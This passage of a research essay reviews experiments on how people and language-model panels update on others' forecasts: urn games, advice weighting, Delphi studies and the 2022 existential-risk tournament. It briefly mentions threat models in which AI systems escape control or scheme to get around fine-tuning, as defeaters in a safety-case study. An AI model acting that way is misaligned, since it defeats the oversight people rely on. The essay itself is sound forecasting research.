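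McKelvey and Page ran an experiment of this kind in 1990 to test their own theorem about announced aggregates. Subjects acted on private information, the experimenters published a statistic summarising everyone's actions, and the subjects revised their actions. This process then repeated. McKelvey and Page compared the subjects with "perfect Bayesians", who would extract all the information in each announcement until they had pooled everything they knew and all gave the same answer. The theory roughly predicted what the subjects did, but they learned less from the announcements than perfect Bayesians would have and pooled only part of their information.

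It is hard to say why they fell short, because the benchmark contained a mistake. *Robin Hanson's Social Science Publications with Short Abstracts* summarises a correction Hanson published in 1996. The original article had miscalculated what subjects should do, given how they were paid, if they considered only the current round. This invalidated its proof that such short-sighted play was also the best strategy for someone thinking ahead. Perhaps some subjects reasoned badly, but others may have had good reason to disguise what they knew early on, since each report could influence what other people revealed later. The subjects did pool their information incompletely, but without a correct prediction for strategic players, this can't be attributed to poor reasoning.

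### Opposite bets on the same urn

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, tested 48 undergraduates in groups of six, using a design that gave them no reason to bluff. Each urn had two compartments. The balls in one were either three-quarters red or three-quarters green, and those in the other were either three-quarters black or three-quarters white. The four possible urns were equally likely. Subjects bet on whether the chosen urn belonged to Group 1 (mostly red with mostly black, or mostly green with mostly white) or Group 2 (mostly red with mostly white, or mostly green with mostly black).

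Every subject first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment. By itself, this draw left the two groups equally likely, whatever its colour. Everyone then saw the same 14 public draws. In half the games, all 14 came from the black and white compartment.

Suppose Alice has privately drawn red and Bob green, and both start at 50% for Group 1. If the first public ball is black, Alice should go up to 62.5% and Bob down to 37.5%. As further draws make it almost certain that the second compartment is mostly black, Alice approaches 75% and Bob 25%. They agree about the public evidence, but their estimates diverge because each combines it with a different private draw.

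The subjects' bets followed this pattern. Disagreement tended to grow over the 15 rounds when the public draws came only from the black and white compartment, and to decline when they came from both compartments. In the second case, the public evidence about red and green eventually outweighed any subject's single private draw.

Subjects could place up to nine bets on each group. A winning bet paid 10 points, and the nth bet on a group cost n points. Someone who thought Group 1 had a 65% chance would stop after six bets on it, since a seventh would cost 7 points and return 6.5 on average. This gave subjects the same incentives as the quadratic score without requiring them to understand a formula. The experimenters picked one round at random to determine the payment, and nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's bets.

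After 15 rounds, the experimenters announced how much all six players together had bet on each group so far, and everyone bet once more. There was no new draw, so the totals were the only new information. If four players had drawn red and two green, and the second compartment was clearly mostly black, the totals would show which private colour was more common and by how much. Each red draw triples the odds of Group 1 and each green draw divides them by three, so the pooled odds are 9 to 1. All six players should finish at 90%, including the two who had been at 25%.

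In the final round, players still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games. Of the 144 final decisions, 16 went against the group that had attracted most of the earlier bets. Practice didn't reduce these decisions, which rose from two in the sessions' first games to five in the second and nine in the third. These players would usually have done better to follow the majority, which had picked the right group in 21 of the 24 games.

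Andreoni and Mylovanov then estimated how far each player's final bet depended on their own earlier bets and on everyone else's. An ideal player would give every earlier bet the same weight, whoever had placed it. The estimated weight was 0.039 for a player's own bets and 0.015 for other people's. If all six players had bet equally heavily, this would mean that each gave their own bets about a third of the total weight, instead of the ideal sixth.

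### Did rationality fail, or knowledge of it?

The players had a common prior and enough information to agree, so Andreoni and Mylovanov concluded that common knowledge of rationality had failed. In their example, two people are perfectly rational, but each thinks the other might be betting at random. Their views move closer together after they see each other's bets, but they still disagree. If each is sure that the other bets at random, neither learns anything.

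But about 20% of players were not rational even in the first round, when they clearly favoured one group although a single private draw gave no reason to prefer either. This share stayed constant throughout the experiment. Those players learned least from others, giving their own earlier bets more than ten times the weight of anyone else's. Players who bet correctly in the first round gave their own bets about 50% more weight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

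Much of the remaining disagreement therefore came from a minority who misread their own evidence and then ignored everyone else's. The group lacked common knowledge of rationality, but some of its members also failed to reason rationally. Once a fifth of a group reasons this way, the others have some reason to doubt what they see, and it would be false to tell them that everyone is rational.

An experimenter can make some of the theorem's assumptions nearly true by instruction. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof uses more than a shared prior. People must also commonly know which prior they share and that each of them updates it by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Reading the instructions aloud to the whole room comes close to making the prior common knowledge, since everyone hears how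 the experimenter will choose the urn and sees that everyone else has heard. But it does not help establish common knowledge that everyone updates by conditionalization.

A comprehension test can exclude people who have misunderstood the rules. If the organiser announces that everyone passed, each player also has evidence that the others understand the rules. But a player can know how many points a bet earns and still not know what to infer from someone else's bet. A test of inference would be more useful, though a perfect score on practice problems wouldn't guarantee correct reasoning in the next game.

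In *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023) gave subjects a reasoning test of seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and told some of them how well their partners had scored. Each member of a pair watched the same 30 public draws from an urn and had to judge whether it held two orange balls and one purple or the reverse. After each draw, subjects stated their own probability and what they thought their partner's was. Nobody had private information, so ideal reasoners would never have disagreed or expected to disagree.

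The subjects did disagree, because they interpreted the same draws differently, and the average subject underestimated how much they would disagree. Learning that their partner had scored in the top half did not change how much disagreement they expected, but learning that the partner had scored in the bottom half increased it. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that people may assume by default that their partner is about as able as they are, in which case learning that the partner scored well tells them little. Even if this information had reduced the disagreement they expected, it would have established only that one person thought well of another, which is well short of common knowledge.

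Computerised partners allow more control, because the experimenter can tell subjects exactly what rule a program follows. Evdokimov and Garfagnini cite a 2012 experiment by Agranov and colleagues, in which subjects reasoned fewer steps ahead when they knew their opponent was a computer choosing at random. If subjects were told that a program applied Bayes' rule, and believed it, they would have no doubts about how their partner reasoned. Such an experiment would test only a person's ability to learn from a reliable partner, not whether several people could come to trust one another's reasoning.

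Trust alone would also not be enough if people misjudge their own evidence. In an earlier experiment that Evdokimov and Garfagnini describe, Oechssler and colleagues used two urns, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with three red and seven blue. Twelve draws from one urn had produced eight red balls and four blue, and subjects estimated the probability that it was the mostly red urn. The correct answer is 97%. Subjects who did well on a reasoning test said 69% on average, and those who did badly said 59%.

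A listener who heard 59% and assumed that the speaker had updated correctly would conclude that the speaker had seen evidence worth less than one extra red ball, when there had been four extra. Common knowledge of rationality therefore matters even to a listener who is keen to learn, because recovering the evidence behind a forecast requires knowing how the forecaster turned it into a number.

### How much weight people put on advice

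Psychologists usually measure how people respond to another person's opinion with a simpler task. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) had people make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate, and revise. The weight on advice is

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If Alice guesses that an event happened in 1850, hears 1890 from an adviser, and changes her answer to 1862, her weight on advice is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Studies of this kind typically find an average weight of about 0.3, although two equally reliable guesses would usually deserve equal weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger attributed this to people knowing the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's.

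Underweighting advice slows convergence but need not prevent it. If two people each move 30% of the way towards the other each round, 40% of the gap is left after one round and 16% after two. Even if they each move only 3% of the way, about half the gap closes in ten rounds.

Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) showed that the average weight people give to advice can be misleading, because people often choose either their own estimate or the adviser's instead of combining them. For example, if five people out of ten ignore their adviser, four go halfway and one adopts the advice, the average weight is 0.3. More rounds of the same advice would bring the four closer to it but would not change the estimates of the five who never move. When a group's median stays the same after disclosure, it helps to know whether everyone moved a little or most people didn't move at all.

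The measured weight on advice also depends heavily on the scale when probabilities are small. Suppose a sceptic about AI risk starts at 0.1%, hears 25%, and moves to 1%. In percentage points, the weight is under 0.04, so the sceptic seems to have ignored the other forecast. In log odds, it is about 0.4, which is above the usual average.

The formula also assumes the best answer lies somewhere between the two estimates. In the urn game with four red private draws and two green, a player who drew red starts at 75%, while the mean of the other five is 55%. The pooled answer is 90%, which is above both, so the right weight on the others' mean is −0.75. For a player who drew green, the right weight is 1.6. A low weight on advice therefore shows that someone made little use of the advice, but not whether they should have moved towards it.

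### Evidence that other people collected

In *Not Learning from Others* (2022), John Conlon and co-authors tested whether people discount what others have learned only because they doubt others' reasoning. If so, the discounting should disappear when everyone can see the raw evidence. Participants guessed the mix of colours in an urn after some draws of their own and some by a teammate. A teammate's draw was as informative as their own, but participants' guesses responded substantially less to it. This was true when they had to learn about the draws by talking, when the experimenter reported the results accurately, and even when they watched the teammate draw the balls.

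Conlon and co-authors rule out distrust and confusion as explanations, and find that it matters whether people help produce the information themselves. This complicates Andreoni and Mylovanov's conclusion, because watching a ball come out of an urn requires no trust in anyone's reasoning. A lack of common knowledge of rationality therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Andreoni and Mylovanov's players learned from public draws that the experimenter presented directly, whereas Conlon's participants discounted draws that belonged to a teammate. These results need not conflict, because the public draws belonged to no particular player. Who gathered the evidence may also matter in group forecasts, where one camp often gathers the evidence that the other has to take into account.

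Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis found a similar discount in a different kind of game, where people guess one after another, each with a private signal and a view of the earlier guesses. Andreoni and Mylovanov report that subjects in the meta-analysis gave their own information about twice as much weight as other people's, which is close to the ratio they found in their own experiment. In all of these habits, people underuse information from others, which keeps their opinions apart.

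### Counting the same evidence twice

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) studied an error that can lead people to agree on a wrong answer. Subjects estimated an unknown number from four independent, equally reliable computer-generated signals. One group saw all four signals, while the other saw the first signal and three reports, each averaging the first signal with one of the others.

Suppose the first signal is 20 and the other three are all 60. The best estimate is the average of the four, 50. Someone in the second group sees 20, 40, 40 and 40. Since each 40 is the average of the first signal and one other, they can work out that the missing signals are all 60 and arrive at 50. If they just average what they see, they get 35, which gives the first signal five times the weight of each of the others.

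Enke and Zimmermann called this mistake correlation neglect. Many subjects made it, although others corrected for the overlap fully or almost fully. Most had the arithmetic skills to get the answer right, but the hard part was apparently noticing that the reports overlapped. Subjects did much better when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying signals.

If everyone in a group makes this mistake, they will all agree on 35, and an observer who looked only at convergence would count that as a success. This error is different from giving other people's opinions too little weight, and the two can sometimes partly cancel out.

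This may have happened in an experiment by Arai, Asako and colleagues (2024), in *Does Observation of Others' Actions Prevent Polarization?*, who adapted the game with two-compartment urns. They showed players an aggregate of everyone's choices once, in an early round, while public draws were still to come. In theory, this prevents polarization, because the aggregate reveals the mix of private draws and later public draws can then no longer divide the group. But players still polarized, and increasingly so as the rounds went on. When players saw the aggregate in every round, polarization did not occur. Most groups converged on the right answer, but some converged on the wrong one.

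Arai and colleagues suggest that correlation neglect explains the difference. The later aggregates largely reflected the same private draws as the earlier ones, but players may have treated each as new evidence. Suppose that other people's choices justify tripling the odds, and that a player who starts at 50% gives them half the proper weight each time an aggregate is announced. After two announcements, the underweighting and the double counting cancel out, and the player reaches the correct answer of 75%. After ten, the player would be at 99.6%. The whole group could then be nearly certain of something that the evidence makes only fairly likely.

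Repetition might also have helped by giving players time to work out what the aggregate meant. To distinguish this from double counting, an experiment could repeat exactly the same aggregate and remind players that it contains nothing new. Players who had been double counting should then stop revising their estimates, while those who had needed time to think should still benefit.

In another version, Arai and colleagues gave some players no private draw. Polarization returned, even though everyone saw the aggregate in every round. The informed players may have realised that uninformed players were likely to follow the crowd, which made the aggregate a less reliable guide to what players knew. They were right to be more cautious about relying on it, but an ideal player would have worked out how much information it still contained and used it.

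### What carries over to AI risk

These experiments give some reason to expect that people would still disagree about AI even if they agreed completely on priors. They also suggest that organisers should show where a forecast came from, so that participants can tell whether ten people have ten separate pieces of evidence or have all read the same essay. Repeating an aggregate forecast is riskier. It may overcome people's reluctance to learn from others, but it may also make a widely shared mistake look well supported.

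The result with uninformed players seems especially relevant when specialists and generalists forecast together. Specialists may think generalists know too little about AI for their median forecast to be very informative, while generalists may think specialists mostly borrowed their views from one another. Both groups then have a reason to discount the aggregate forecast, and announcing it more often doesn't address either reason.

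Still, the biases in the laboratory look too small to explain forecasts that hardly move. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% joins five people at 25% and averages all six forecasts in log odds, giving their own a third of the total weight, as the average player did in the urn game. The sceptic's forecast would rise to 4.6%. Even if they gave their own forecast two thirds of the weight, about as much as the worst fifth of players did, it would rise to 0.7%. The comparison is rough, because betting on urns differs from forecasting extinction. But a sceptic who stays near 0.1% is giving other people's forecasts far less weight than most players did, and probably disagrees with them about something more basic than how much evidence each person has seen.

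The most important difference is that everyone in the laboratory knows how strong the evidence is. A red ball is three times as likely to come from a mostly red compartment as from a mostly green one. Forecasters of AI risk have no such figure for a successful safety test or a sudden gain in capability. The urn game does show how such news could divide people who interpret it the same way. Evidence that AI is improving quickly might raise one person's risk estimate and lower another's, if the first expects powerful systems to escape control and the second expects them to help prevent disasters. Players could resolve such a disagreement by pooling six private draws of equal quality. Forecasters would have to compare years of reading and experience, and they don't agree on how much weight any of it deserves.

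Quick feedback also lets people learn whom to trust. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers gained reputations rapidly when people could see how accurate they had been, and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. Experimenters can reveal the answer to an urn game within the hour, but forecasters can judge someone's estimate of extinction by 2100 only by that person's record on other questions.

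## The Delphi method and feedback of the group median

Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, so they can't judge one another's answers by reputation. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the method in the early 1950s. They wanted to combine the judgments of several experts without a committee meeting, where one forceful speaker can sway the rest and people are reluctant to abandon positions they have taken in public.

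*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) explains the procedure using a forecast of the world's population in 2000. In the first round, each expert gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organisers then send everyone the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, and ask for a second estimate with reasons. In the third round, they add a summary of the reasons behind the high and low estimates, and experts say which arguments they find unconvincing. In the fourth round, experts see these objections and give a final estimate. The median of the final estimates becomes the group's answer.

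On this schedule, experts see the group's number a full round before they see anyone's reasons. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most of RAND's exercises the spread of answers shrank with every round, mostly between the first and the second. If studies on Brown's schedule follow the same pattern, their answers converge mostly before the experts have seen anyone's reasons.

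### The RAND experiments

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the first application of the Delphi method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, after it had been secret for about ten years. They had asked seven experts to take the role of a Soviet planner, choose which American industries to attack, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

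The experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart. After the first, an interviewer asked each expert to reconstruct the reasoning behind their estimate and break it down by industry. Interviews after the third questionnaire cleared up ambiguities. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. Brown puts the final ratio at about 3 to 1, while heise online gives a final range of 167 to 360, or about 2 to 1. By either figure, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank by at least three quarters on a logarithmic scale.

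The experts came much closer to agreeing on the number of bombs than on the targets. Their target lists were still quite different, and only the steel industry appeared on all of them. Someone who saw only the estimates would have thought the panel agreed far more than it did. The same could happen with AI risk if two people both say 10% but one expects a terrorist to misuse an AI system and the other expects the system to escape control.

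Dalkey and Helmer had no comparison group, so their experiment can't show what effect the feedback had. In a small RAND study in 1964, staff members answered almanac questions with known numerical answers. One group completed four questionnaires with feedback, and a control group answered twice without feedback. Answers converged in both groups, which Brown takes as evidence that merely reconsidering a question brings answers closer together. The group with feedback converged more, but its median was no more accurate in the second round than the control group's.

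People's first answers include mistakes and wild guesses, and they correct many of these when they reconsider, even without seeing the group median. A study that only compares the spread of answers before and after disclosure will therefore overestimate how much the disclosure reduced it.

### Accuracy, and the case for conformity

The method's record on accuracy is better than the almanac study suggests. Robert Campbell randomly assigned students in two business forecasting seminars to either Delphi or ordinary discussion. They forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966, and Brown reports that the Delphi groups were more accurate. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that anonymous feedback more often improved a group's accuracy, while face-to-face discussion more often reduced it.

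Rowe and Wright reviewed the published experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups outperformed statistical groups, in which the organiser combines the answers of people who never interact, in 12 studies. They did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warned that most laboratory versions differ so much from RAND's original that it is hard to generalise about the method. Laboratory studies typically used students and almanac questions, and fed back a statistic without reasons.

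Rowe and Wright were more sceptical about convergence. The spread of answers usually falls over the rounds, but people can change their answers without changing what they think. They discuss a 1979 experiment in which John Rohrbaugh asked Delphi participants for their individual judgments again after the exercise had ended. Agreement had increased little, which suggests that participants had complied with the group more than been persuaded by it.

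Some versions of the procedure encourage experts to conform to the group. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes asking only those outside the interquartile range to defend or re-evaluate their answers. They therefore have to write an explanation or move closer to the median. Anonymity protects them from colleagues' disapproval but doesn't save them this work. Dalkey, in *Delphi*, says that RAND's procedure did not aim for unanimity and normally ended with some spread, partly to limit pressure to conform.

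False feedback offers a more direct test, because participants can't learn anything true from it. In a study of goals for teacher education, published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told participants that the group had given a high rating to an item it had rated below average. In the next round, participants rated the item well above average. The result shows that a fabricated number can produce convergence, so convergence alone is no sign that a panel has pooled what it knows. It doesn't prove that participants were afraid to stand out, since a sensible person who trusted the organisers would have taken the rating as evidence.

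RAND, which invented the Delphi method, later published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. That judgment seems too harsh given the accuracy results that Rowe and Wright later collected. Sackman's criticism is stronger when applied to how people interpret the final round. Daye (2018) concluded that, for the form of Delphi most common today, reading convergence across rounds as consensus "appears not to be justified".

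### Less diversity, with and without more accuracy

Jan Lorenz and co-authors (2011) examined how social influence affects a group's estimates when there is a right answer. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the mean of the group's previous estimates, or every individual estimate, depending on the question.

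When students saw other people's estimates, their answers became less diverse and they grew more confident, but their collective error did not fall significantly. As the range of answers shrank, the truth often ended up near its edge or outside it, so the spread was a misleading measure of uncertainty.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result. They assigned 1,360 people to online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from images, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants gave one estimate alone and then revised it twice. In decentralised networks, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In centralised networks, one person was connected to everybody. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

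The mean estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks. In the centralised ones it moved towards the central person's estimate, which helped only when that estimate lay in the direction of the correct answer. Becker and co-authors explain the improvement in decentralised networks by the fact that people whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less, so the rest of the group moved towards them.

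The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose the group's mean is m, and a person who starts at x moves a fraction w of the way towards it. Averaged over everyone, the change in the mean is

change in mean = −cov(w, x),

where cov(w, x) is the covariance between how far people are willing to move and where they started. If everyone moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero and the mean stays exactly where it was, however much the group converges. The mean rises if people with low estimates are readier to move than people with high ones, and falls in the opposite case.

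The five forecasters at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20% have a mean of 6.2%. If the lower three move halfway to the mean and the other two stay put, the mean rises to 8.0%. If only the upper two move halfway, it falls to 4.5%. When a group estimates a number of sweets, the people who hold firm may well be the more skilled ones. Dalkey found something similar at RAND, where how far people revised their answers depended on their distance from the truth as well as from the median. But nobody can check whether the forecasters who hold firm on extinction by 2100 are the accurate ones, and some may hold firm because they have staked their careers on their view.

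The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Lorenz's students all saw the same information about the group, so no central person dominated, and in theory the mean could have either stayed the same or become modestly more accurate. With only 12 sessions and six questions, such a gain would have been hard to detect. Lorenz and co-authors also measured collective error on a logarithmic scale, whereas Becker and co-authors focused on the ordinary mean. The choice of scale matters when answers span several orders of magnitude.

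In forecasts of AI risk too, the statistic that an organiser feeds back can change the result and make the forecasts converge, even if the forecasters learn nothing new about AI. If all five forecasters move halfway to their mean of 6.2%, the mean stays the same, but the median rises from 1% to 3.6% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.2% to 5.3%. If they move halfway to their median of 1% instead, the median stays the same and the mean falls to 3.6%.

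### Disclosing reasons as well as numbers

Forecasters who see each other's reasons can do more than move towards the group median. If they learn why a colleague said 20%, they can check whether the argument is new to them, whether it is sound, and whether several others are relying on it too.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a Delphi-like exercise that Australian researchers on ecological risk and biosecurity helped develop. Participants first research the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for evidence on each side and makes sure that people understand the question in the same way. Afterwards everyone gives a second private estimate, with no requirement to agree, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

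Defining the question precisely can by itself narrow the spread of forecasts. If one participant says 10% because she counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and another says 2% because he counts only extinction, they may hold the same view of the future. Once the facilitator specifies one definition, their numbers should converge, even though neither has conformed or been persuaded. Surveys that ask about AI risk once, without clarifying the question with respondents, leave such differences in the data.

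There is fairly good evidence that this kind of discussion helps on questions with answers. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, cite two studies, by Hanea and colleagues (2021) and by Fraser and colleagues (2023), in which deliberation improved experts' calibration even though everyone had the same background material. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Participants presumably corrected one another's reading of the evidence, since they had no private documents to pool. But people in the IDEA protocol see the numbers and the reasons together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributes. The 2022 tournament on existential risk likewise moved from private forecasts to exchanges of arguments within and between teams.

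### A Delphi panel on AI risk

The headline figures from the 2025 Delphi study of AI risk by Saeri and colleagues are the experts' judgments after three rounds. They don't show how much any expert's judgments changed over those rounds.

Of the 272 experts, 58 (21%) did not complete all three rounds, so a small shift in the panel's median between rounds could easily be due to people leaving. If all 58 had started above the median on some question, the median of the remaining 214 would be at about the 39th percentile of the original answers, or at about the 61st if all 58 had started below it. The actual departures were surely less lopsided than that.

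The study's consensus threshold, which covered only the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, doesn't measure movement either. A panel could meet it in the first round, before seeing any feedback, or move a long way towards agreement and still miss it. Meeting the threshold means only that the final answers are close by that definition, so finding the effect of disclosure requires comparing them with the first-round answers.

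In many other Delphi studies, the threshold decides when the exercise stops. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a bibliometric review, says that organisers continue until the answers are stable, the panel reaches consensus, or a planned number of rounds is over. It adds that people often treat the resulting consensus as evidence. *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method* describes repeating the rounds until the panel meets a consensus criterion set in advance. But if organisers keep asking until the spread of answers falls below some value, a spread below that value is guaranteed whenever they stop for that reason, so they can report it as their reason for stopping but not as a finding about how much the experts agree.

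Stability of answers between rounds is a better reason to stop than consensus, because it allows a panel to finish with two camps. A few early Delphi studies ended with opinions clustered around two separate values. Such a split may be the most accurate description of expert opinion on AI risk, in which case further rounds would mostly reflect how willing each camp is to keep answering questionnaires.

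### Language models as the panel

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced the human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and a defeater is a doubt about one of its steps. Barrett and colleagues wanted a reproducible way to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. They gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. After each round, the instances received summary statistics and the individual answers, then estimated again. The process stopped when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

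That threshold is very loose for small probabilities. The five forecasts, which range from 0.1% to 20%, have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so they would count as a consensus in the first round, even though the odds for the highest forecast are 250 times those for the lowest.

The final estimate is a weighted mean that gives more weight to instances that changed their answers less between rounds. This assumes that stubborn forecasters are more accurate, which Becker and co-authors had to establish from data. The weighting also penalises an instance that improves its forecast after reading a good argument.

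Seven of the eight defeaters received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten runs of the whole process, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points, and Barrett and colleagues count this consistency in the method's favour. It makes the numbers reproducible, but fifty instances of one model share the same training and probably most of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.5, all fifty together would be about as reliable as two independent forecasters.

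The remaining variation is still large for a safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in a small safety-case fragment with seven independent components requires 99.3% confidence in each component. A method whose results vary by several points from run to run can't distinguish 99.3% from 95%.

They also tested the panel on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and found it better calibrated than the platform's human forecasters. But the panel's probabilities were less extreme, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones very well. A more useful result was that the panel tended to be wrong more often where its members disagreed more, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). If this holds up, the spread of answers helps identify which forecasts to distrust, and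 a procedure designed to reduce the spread would make it less informative.

In December 2025, Schneider and Schramm tested whether models forecast better after reading one another's work. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Each panel of three consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of the same model. The members forecast independently, read all three forecasts and rationales, and then forecast again. In half the conditions all members received the same background facts, and in the other half each received different ones.

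The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. Schneider and Schramm calculated it for each panel's median:

| Panel | Background facts | Before | After | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
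| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

When different models had the same facts, the gain was equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. This is the only statistically significant change in the table, and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for making four comparisons. The usual correction would require a p value below 0.0125, and the p value for this result is slightly above that.

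They had expected the largest gains where each model knew something the others didn't. This didn't happen, but the background facts, which a model had summarised from Metaculus comments, didn't significantly improve even the independent forecasts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models can pool information. Its main analysis also doesn't report how much the members' forecasts converged, so it is evidence about accuracy only.

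No panel in the experiment forecast twice without seeing the others' work, as RAND's control group did in 1964. The panels of identical models are a partial substitute. They also had a second attempt and did not improve, so reconsideration alone is less likely to explain the mixed panels' gain. With models, it would be cheap to run the full comparison between showing panelists the number, the number with reasons, or nothing, both on questions about AI risk and on questions with known answers. The results might not carry over to people, who have reputations to protect and can remember their earlier forecasts, but they would show which kind of disclosure changes a forecast.

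## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked in its 2023 report why "rational forecasters" with incentives to persuade each other had not converged after months of debate.

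The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but some summaries swap the two numbers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The 80 experts were 32 AI specialists, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general.

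Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock began planning the tournament in 2021, when they could find no systematic survey of existential risks. Many people instead cited the personal estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord had published in a 2020 book. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Because the forecasters all used these definitions, differing definitions can explain little of their disagreement.

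### Four stages

Karger set out the design in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published:

| Stage | Whom participants worked with | Forecasts they could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Only their own |
| 2 | A team of their own kind, all superforecasters or all experts | Their teammates' |
| 3 | A mixed team of superforecasters and experts | Their new teammates' |
| 4 | The same mixed team | Those of other teams |

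Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and their written reasons came to more than five million words. Everyone forecast the long-run risks and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

Participants therefore saw other people's forecasts from the second stage onwards, always together with the arguments. Karger does not mention a median for all experts or all superforecasters at any stage, and "the forecasts of other teams" could mean team medians or individual answers. Someone in a mixed team learned what a few teammates thought and had to infer everyone else's views. This differs greatly from the setting of McKelvey and Page's theorem, which assumes that one aggregate is announced publicly.

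The organisers followed the Delphi method in starting with private forecasts, but participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw each other's forecasts and reasons earlier than in many Delphi studies. The 2025 journal article says that giving up anonymity "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private, before they have committed themselves publicly. These passages appear in *Deep Analysis*, a language model's unverified comparison of the 2023 and 2025 versions of the paper.

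The published descriptions mention no group that was kept from seeing other people's forecasts. The organisers surveyed members of the public to compare their estimates with the participants' and to test different ways of asking the questions, but the public took no part in the debates. Without a group that spent the four months alone and forecast again in October, nobody can say how far the two camps would have moved without contact. Disclosure may have had no effect, or it may have kept the camps from moving further apart.

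### What the organisers paid for

Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers could also reward accuracy on questions that resolved by 2030. For questions with later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for how well they predict another group's median. Karger and colleagues had argued for this kind of measure in March 2022, a few months before the tournament, as a way to score judgments when the outcomes won't be known in time.

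On each question about a later date, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the median forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the actual medians. A forecaster who knows only that the other group is well informed and trying hard has a reason to study the evidence, because her best guess at the group's median is whatever the evidence supports.

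This fails when a forecaster knows how the other group thinks. An AI expert who believes the risk is 10% may know that superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. She can predict that their median will be 0.4%, get a high score, and still believe the risk is 10%. The reciprocal score measures only how well she predicts the group's answer, not her own forecast about AI.

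An expert who correctly predicts the superforecasters' median learns nothing new if only the median is disclosed. If she and the superforecasters had a common prior and trusted each other's reasoning, knowing their median would already have changed her own estimate. Since it hasn't, she must think that their low number comes from different starting assumptions or from not having understood the arguments, and announcing the median would give her no reason to reconsider.

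### How far the medians moved

Karger gave the medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100 before and after contact:

| | Private forecasts | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
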